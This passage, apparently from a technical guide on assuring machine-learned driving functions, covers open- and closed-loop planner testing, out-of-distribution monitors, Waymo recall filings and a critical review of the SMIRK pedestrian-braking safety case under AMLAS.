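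Collision scores on recorded data can even improve as closed-loop driving gets worse. *iPad* (2025) compares open-loop and closed-loop results for 20 checkpoints from each of two versions of a planner. The open-loop progress score rose with closed-loop performance, but the collision scores were negatively correlated with it. The paper suggests this is because recorded traffic doesn't react. A team that used a recorded collision score for early stopping could therefore keep a checkpoint that drives worse.

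#### A partly closed-loop test

Fully closed-loop simulation takes a lot of computing, and its images often look artificial. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, propose a cheaper test, which they built into the second version of NAVSIM:

1. The planner receives a real recorded scene and plans four seconds ahead. The software scores the plan and works out where the car would end up.
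2. The planner plans again from artificial views of the scene, which the software has rendered in advance. Their positions lie up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path, and at several distances along it.
3. The software averages the second set of scores, giving most weight to views close to where the car would have ended up, and multiplies the result by the first score.

Across 83 planners, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. Computing it takes about 13 runs of the planner per scene instead of 80. But the planners received the true positions of other road users, so the result doesn't show how detection errors affect driving. The simulated pedestrians also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

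In another of their experiments, a camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on artificial copies of the same views and 44.2 on artificial views away from the human driver's path. Switching to artificial images lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so most of the drop probably came from the planner's difficulty with unfamiliar positions.

#### Variation between runs and training seeds

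Repeating a closed-loop test can change the score considerably. Wang and colleagues put the variation on Bench2Drive at about five points for the same model, and most published scores come from a single run. Two planners in their comparison scored 76.2 and 73.9, so another run could easily reverse their order. *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports that CARLA can produce different outcomes even when the random seed for the traffic is fixed.

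Driving scores also vary with the training seed. *MOVER* (2026) reports an average driving score of 96.52 over three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.65. The closest comparison model averaged 95.92. The new method scored higher with every seed, but the 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from −0.47 to 1.67 points, so three seeds were too few to establish an improvement.

Open-loop scores may not reveal differences in how planners drive. In *CLOVER* (2026), three training seeds gave NAVSIM scores within 0.02 points of each other, but the three planners could still drive differently.

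*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares recorded and physical tests of the same models, but on a robot arm rather than a vehicle. Four copies of one model, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, had held-out errors that differed by about 1%. Yet in ten attempts with each copy, the arm started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem, underspecification, in image classifiers.

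### Integration testing in AMLAS

In the sixth stage of AMLAS, deployment, the team tests the model as part of the whole system. The team chooses operational scenarios, such as changing lanes or stopping at a red light, and checks the system's behaviour against its safety requirements. For the invented car, one scenario could be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and passing would depend on whether the car stops in time.

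Hawkins and colleagues describe several ways to run these tests, each with a different weakness. A simulator can close the loop, but it may differ from the real environment. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's real hardware to a simulated environment, which can expose problems such as slow processing. On a test track, trained drivers can take over, but the team can stage only a limited range of scenes. In a shadow deployment, the new software runs in real traffic while another system controls the car. The images are realistic, but the test is open-loop because the new software's mistakes don't affect how the car drives.

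The team also keeps an erroneous behaviour log, which it fills in partly from the results of internal testing and verification. The log lists the wrong outputs the team expects from the model and the wrong inputs the model may receive, so that engineers can plan a safe response to each. For example, if a parked car briefly hides a pedestrian and the model doesn't detect them for a few frames, the system can assume the pedestrian is still there.

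Another example in the guidance is a majority vote over several frames, to compensate for a pedestrian detector that doesn't reach its required 80% accuracy in every frame. With five frames, independent errors and an accuracy of 80%, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If the detector makes the same mistake in all five frames, voting doesn't help. The log should therefore record how long misses last and how far away the pedestrians are.

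Finally, the car has to check its operating assumptions while it drives. If the detector is meant for daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control to a human driver when it gets too dark, but this reduces the risk only if the driver is ready to take over. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to work out what hazards follow when an assumption fails, and to have a way of reducing the risk.

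### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A light sensor can detect darkness, but a car may also meet conditions that nobody listed. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing inputs with the training data statistically, or using the model's own confidence. One common method describes each image by a list of features *z* from inside the network, and calculates its distance from the training images:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

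Here $\mu$ is the average of the training features and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. A difference counts for more if the feature hardly varied in training. The monitor flags the image when the distance exceeds a threshold.

That threshold is another hyper-parameter. Suppose the invented team sets it so that the monitor flags 1% of clear validation frames. At ten frames per second, that is 360 flags per hour of clear driving, far too many for the car to stop or hand over control each time. The team could require ten flagged frames in a row, but this would delay the response by a second, during which the car travels 11 metres at 40 km/h.

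Clear frames show how often the monitor raises a false alarm. To find out whether the monitor recognises unfamiliar conditions, the team has to withhold some conditions for tuning and others for testing, as it does for the detector. The team could tune the threshold on fog and snow, then test once on smoke, low sun and fresh clear drives.

The team should test the monitor and detector together. Suppose the monitor flags 800 of 1,000 foggy sightings, and the detector misses 300, of which 210 were flagged. The monitor has found 80% of the foggy sightings, but the detector misses 90 of the 200 unflagged sightings, or 45%. This could happen in patchy fog, where most of the image looks clear but a dense patch hides a pedestrian.

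Recent results give little reason to rely only on monitors that flag unfamiliar images. The camera-based methods that Taylor and colleagues tried in 2026 could not identify fog. A detector's confidence scores are no better as a warning, because the pedestrians it misses get no score. Some pedestrians are also hard to detect in familiar scenes, which these monitors would not flag.

### Waymo's recalls

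Some failures appear only after a system is in use. In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault in 3,067 vehicles. A car would stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended.

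Waymo's software already had a feature that made the car move when it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also looking into an incident on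 12 January and similar ones involving school buses in Austin. It has not yet determined the probable cause.

According to the filing, the fault came from the August release, but the field for describing the cause is blank. The filing doesn't show whether the problem lay in training data, inadequate testing or other software, or whether the changed prediction method was a learned model. It does show why a team has to test components together. A new predictor could be more accurate on recorded traffic and still trigger an old feature at the wrong moment.

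The second case is a recall over flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo responded the same day by restricting when and where its cars could drive if the risk of flooding was high. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

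The car had detected the water, so a better detection score alone might not have changed the outcome. The cause field is again blank, and it is unclear from the filing whether training data, testing or other software was at fault. The interim remedy narrows the ODD but does not establish whether the car would now stop for floodwater. In June, Waymo filed another recall, covering up to 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

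### Evidence that lapses after a change

AMLAS requires the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update to the component. How much of the earlier evidence remains valid depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence the team can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with or without new hyper-parameters | Final test result, detection threshold and integration results, plus the monitor's threshold if it uses the network's features | Checks on unchanged data and labels |
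| New detection threshold only | Miss and false-alarm rates at the old threshold, and integration results | Confidence scores from the same weights |
| New camera or mounting position | Everything in the first row, plus the argument that the images represent what the car will see | Safety requirements, list of conditions and labelling rules |
| New tracking, prediction or planning software | Integration and other closed-loop results | The detector's results on recorded images |

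If the team has saved the confidence scores from the final test, it can calculate the miss rate at another threshold without running the detector again. However, using those results to choose the threshold would be tuning on the final test set.

A new camera can change the detector's behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Old images may still be useful for training, but the team needs a final test with images from the new camera.

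Open-loop tests are also unreliable for deciding whether to release an update. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examines 12 training runs that updated a planner called PlanTF. It applies two release rules, based on different measures of average error on recorded data. Six updates passed each rule, and seven passed at least one. All seven drove worse than the original planner in the closed-loop tests, although the difference was clearly larger than chance for only three. In one case, the average error fell by 1.5 metres while the closed-loop score dropped from 0.528 to 0.454.

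One of these error measures still ranked the 12 updates in much the same order as a closed-loop test did, with a correlation of 0.77. A team could use it to help find the most promising update, but not to show that the update was better than the version already in use. Before releasing the update, the team should drive both versions several times each on the same closed-loop routes.

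## Putting the evidence into a safety case and reviewing it

Few complete safety cases for learned driving functions are public. One covers SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that a Swedish research project built so that others could study its safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* how they followed all six stages of AMLAS and produced the 34 documents it requires. They also published the code and the images. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

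### The SMIRK braking system

SMIRK assists a human driver and can only brake. A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would reach one within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector. When the detector finds a person, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air. The car brakes at full power only if the image passes every check.

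The project kept the ODD very small so that it could complete the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road between green fields, in clear daylight and without other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

SMIRK's requirements include 93% accuracy within 80 m of the car, at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m, and false positives in at most 0.1% of images. The limit on false positives is strict because a workshop ranked needless braking above missed pedestrians as a hazard, as Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. If SMIRK misses someone, the driver can still brake, but needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. This reasoning depends on an attentive driver and would not apply to a self-driving car.

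### Data and training

The simulator's catalogue has eight human figures. Each walked or ran through the same 616 scripted movements, across the road or along it, while a camera on a stationary car recorded them. The team also filmed five basic shapes to represent objects that are not pedestrians.

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual clothes | Cylinder |
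| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Final test | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Each figure appears in only one of these sets, so the detector can't score well on the tests by recognising a coat it has seen before. The team used about 80% of the development data for training and the rest for validation, and kept frames from the same video together. However, the scripted movements and scenery are the same in every set. Only the figure or shape and the drifting clouds change, so the tests measure very little beyond generalisation to new figures.

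The detector is YOLOv5s, a ready-made network with about 7.5 million weights. The team trained it from scratch for 10 epochs, in batches of eight images, with the default loss and training algorithm. They then used 27,843 validation images to set the detection threshold at 0.448, which kept false positives within the limit. YOLOv5 normally chooses between saved versions of the model using a score based mostly on how precisely the boxes fit. The team replaced this with a score that requires only 50% overlap, because an assessor can understand it more easily.

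Engineers from a company that took no part in developing the detector ran the final test, as AMLAS recommends.

### Test results

The internal test set has 139,526 images and the final test set has 208,884. The last requirement in the table concerns runs of five consecutive frames.

| Requirement | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with monitor | Final test, detector alone | Final test, with monitor |
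|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 93% detected within 80 m | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame runs within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it does. The detector produces too many false positives without the monitor, and 2.3% of five-frame runs still contain two or more misses when the monitor is used. The written limit for such runs is 1%, but the published results use 3% without explanation.

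The team also calculated the percentages in the first two rows as shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian, which understates the detection rate. Among images that contain a pedestrian, the detector and monitor together found 98% within 80 m. Dividing by all images also slightly understates the miss rate within 50 m, giving 3.2% instead of 3.4%.

#### The construction worker

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. In the final test, the monitor rejected every basic shape, but it also rejected many people. The next table shows the number of misses at all distances.

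| Group in the final test | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Running | 56,846 | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Walking | 145,866 | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

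The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m of the car, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The final test has roughly 29,000 images of each figure within that distance, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of the worker's images. The 7% limit applies to the average over all figures, but SMIRK must also meet a separate requirement to identify pedestrians within 50 m whatever their appearance.

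Borg and colleagues do not comment on the worker. They call children the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK misses them in only 0.81% of images within 50 m. Nearly all the missed children in the table were more than 80 m away, where a child covers very few pixels.

The monitor may have worked as designed, since it rejects whatever does not resemble the training data, and nobody in that data wears work clothes. In use, the consequences could be worse than expected from the miss rate, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. The monitor did remove 307 false positives within 80 m. About half of the original false positives were pyramids, and the rest were children with badly placed bounding boxes, for whom braking would have been right.

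The internal test did not reveal this problem because its two figures wear office or casual clothes. The problem showed up in the final test only because the project had held back a different kind of figure.

People partly outside the image had the highest miss rate. The team calls them occluded, but they are only entering or leaving the camera's view. The ODD has no vans, so nobody in the images is partly hidden behind a parked van.

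#### Driving tests in the simulator

The team then tested SMIRK in a moving car. Six things could vary between scenarios, including the pedestrian's starting point and the car's speed, for a total of 2,430 possible combinations. The team planned 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of values.

SMIRK began braking at the first possible frame in all 25 scenarios. The team's rule only requires the car to start braking, so all 25 count as passes, even though the car hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s. With the brakes of the invented car from the earlier example, it would have slowed by about 6 m/s, so a reviewer should ask why it hardly slowed.

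In about half the scenarios, the car's recorded speed also falls outside the planned range. In one scenario, the car was meant to be fast, at 15 to 20 m/s, but its recorded speed is 3.73 m/s. The tests may therefore not cover every pair of values.

In another 13 scenarios with basic shapes, SMIRK never braked. It also passed when the scenarios were repeated with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values.

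### How much the SMIRK tests establish

The held-out tests are good evidence that the detector itself generalises to new figures in this simulator, but much weaker evidence about people in general, because the final test has more than 200,000 images but only three figures. Even if all three had passed and were a random sample, up to 63% of other figures could still fail, at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

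The simulator leaves larger questions open. A simulated scene contains only what someone scripts, so the detector never had to tell a person from a tree stump or a dog. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the value of their negative examples. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical signature, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the driving results. Some of these researchers had found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in another simulator.

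The team mostly took its percentage limits from earlier examples. The 93% comes from an illustrative requirement in AMLAS, and the limits on misses and false positives draw on an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The team says it validated the 93% in a feasibility study and then in the driving tests. This shows that SMIRK can reach 93%, but a system that only just reached it might still be unsafe. To justify the number, the team would need to start from a tolerable rate of collisions and work back to the detector, as in the stop-sign example. The distances are better justified, because the team checked the four-second warning time against braking distances. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range.

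Much of this evidence would no longer be valid if the ODD were expanded. The 2021 paper by Borg and colleagues describes a planned next version with curves, weather, several pedestrians and some real images. That version would need new data and a new final test.

Paterson and colleagues cited SMIRK in 2025 as an independent study that critically evaluates AMLAS, but they did not re-examine its results. The SMIRK team was independent in that it included none of AMLAS's inventors, though it invited them to give a workshop. Paterson and colleagues present a newer driving case, the stop-sign detector, only as an illustration, and they report no measured test results for it.

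### A safety argument for the invented detector

The invented team can set out its own argument on a single page. Its main claim is that the car will stop in time for pedestrians. The context is one version of the detector with a fixed threshold, in the three cities where the team collected its data, in dry weather, at up to 40 km/h. The main claim depends on six smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection that would defeat it |
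|---|---|---|---|
| A miss rate of 7% leaves the car time to stop | Braking analysis and closed-loop tests | Misses last only a few frames | One pedestrian in fourteen goes undetected in every frame |
| The test sightings are new to the detector | Audit of the split and log of accesses | The audit found every link between the data sets | Most test images lie within 5 m of a training image |
| The true miss rate on the sampled source is at most 7% | 120 misses in 2,000 sightings, with an upper limit of 6.9% | The sightings are independent | They show only 200 people |
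| The test drives represent the conditions of use | Number of sightings in each condition | At most 21% of sightings are at night | The fleet works mainly in the evening |
| The car notices when it leaves those conditions | Tests of the monitor in fog and rain | The monitor works in patchy fog | It misses a dense patch in an otherwise clear scene |
| The car runs the detector that the team tested | Version record and tests on the car's computer | Nobody changed the weights, threshold or camera afterwards | Engineers compressed the network after the final test |

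The argument depends on all six claims. If a reviewer gives each one a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. Extra evidence for a strong claim can't make up for a weak one, so a team with money for more tests should spend it on the claim it doubts most.

An objection can defeat a claim without proving the detector unsafe. If the 2,000 sightings are of only 200 people, the upper limit can rise above 7%, as it did in the earlier example. The true miss rate may still be below 7%, but the test no longer gives enough reason to believe it. The claim about night driving fails too, because the team also assumed that the sightings were independent when calculating the 21%.

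The team could answer this objection by testing on more people. It could also restrict the claim to slower roads, where the car needs less distance to stop, and show that a higher miss rate is tolerable there.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer's job is to look for objections like these. In Britain, Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) has a separate edition for people who review the safety cases of automated vehicles. For a learned detector under AMLAS, a reviewer could ask the following questions, in the order in which the team does the work:

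| Question | Where to find the answer | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the limit on misses come from? | Safety requirements and the record of their validation | The number matches an example in the guidance, with no analysis of the vehicle |
| What did the team keep together when it split the data? | Data generation log | The team promises only that no image appears in two sets |
| How many settings, seeds and saved versions did it try? | Model development log | The log describes only the winning model |
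| How often did anyone run a model on the final test set, and who learned the results? | Verification log | The first entry is the test that passed |
| How many different people and drives does the test contain? | Verification results | The report counts only images |
| Which conditions have few sightings or none? | Data requirements and data validation results | The report gives a coverage percentage without the counts |
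| Do the results apply the limits in the requirements? | Safety requirements and verification results, side by side | A limit changed between the two |
| What does the monitor do to the miss rate of each group? | Verification results and erroneous behaviour log | The report discusses only the false alarms that the monitor prevents |
| What counts as a pass when the car drives? | Operational scenarios and integration results | The car can pass a test and still hit someone |
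| Is the tested version the one in the car? | Deployment records | The library, weights or threshold differ |

Several of these questions would have exposed the problems in SMIRK. The reviewer has to compare the documents, because each can look sound on its own. Recalculating a few percentages from the raw counts also helps, and the reviewer should ask for the counts if the team has published only percentages.

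A team can also meet the wording of a requirement without meeting its purpose. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require equal numbers of images for each road sign. The data contain too few images of signs that warn of particular animals, so the team merges these signs into one class to balance the data set. This may be harmless if the car should respond to all of them in the same way. A reviewer should ask the team for that justification, because the data set would be balanced even without it.

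The reviewer should also find out who made each judgement. Independent engineers ran SMIRK's final test, but three of the paper's authors decided at a meeting that SMIRK had passed two of the checks based on the driving tests. All three worked for organisations that led or supported the detector's development. Borg and colleagues report that the industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The project therefore removed most of the record of which partner did what, and the team accepts that this weakens the study.

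### The dispute over safety cases

Critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias, where the people who write the case start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for evidence to support it. A British inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft had assumed from the start that it was safe, and that the work had become largely a paperwork exercise. One of the aircraft had caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people.

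SMIRK gives this worry some support. The changed limit and the missed construction worker may both be honest oversights, but they make the system look better than it is. A team that hoped to find SMIRK unsafe would probably have noticed them.

Another worry is paper compliance, where a team produces every document but nobody asks whether the documents support the safety claims. AMLAS provides argument patterns, which are standard arguments with blanks for the details of each project. In SMIRK's safety case, the final argument for each stage is little more than a list of the documents that fill those blanks. The reader still has to work out whether those documents support the claim. Learned components make this harder because there is no agreed rule for how much testing is enough.

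Paterson and colleagues accept that reusing arguments can be dangerous if people apply them to the wrong system, but say a pattern reduces this risk because it separates the general reasoning from the details each team must supply. They also argue that a safety case exposes its assumptions, so others can challenge them. This last point is strong when the case is public. For example, anyone can find the problem with the construction worker because the SMIRK team published its counts. The point is weaker for a commercial case that only the company and its chosen assessor can read.

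Defenders also point out that a safety case can change after release, though this helps only if someone reopens it. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Its use in clinics revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design, and the team went back to its original hazard analysis.

Paterson and colleagues attribute the method's weaknesses mostly to how people develop machine learning. They say developers tend to ask whether the technology is safe, when they should ask about the whole system around it. This is probably true, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who also object to how people use the method in practice. Paterson and colleagues say that published studies offer some evidence that teams can apply AMLAS in several industries, and that they are still evaluating how well it works. None of this shows that a project with a safety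 case produces a safer car than a similar project without one.

Giving up safety cases would not remove the bias, because developers would still want to believe in their product. Strigini notes that people still claim high levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence. A written argument at least gives an outsider something specific to challenge. A company could ask an independent reviewer to try to refute each claim, and keep the unanswered objections in the safety case, where the person who approves the release will see them.
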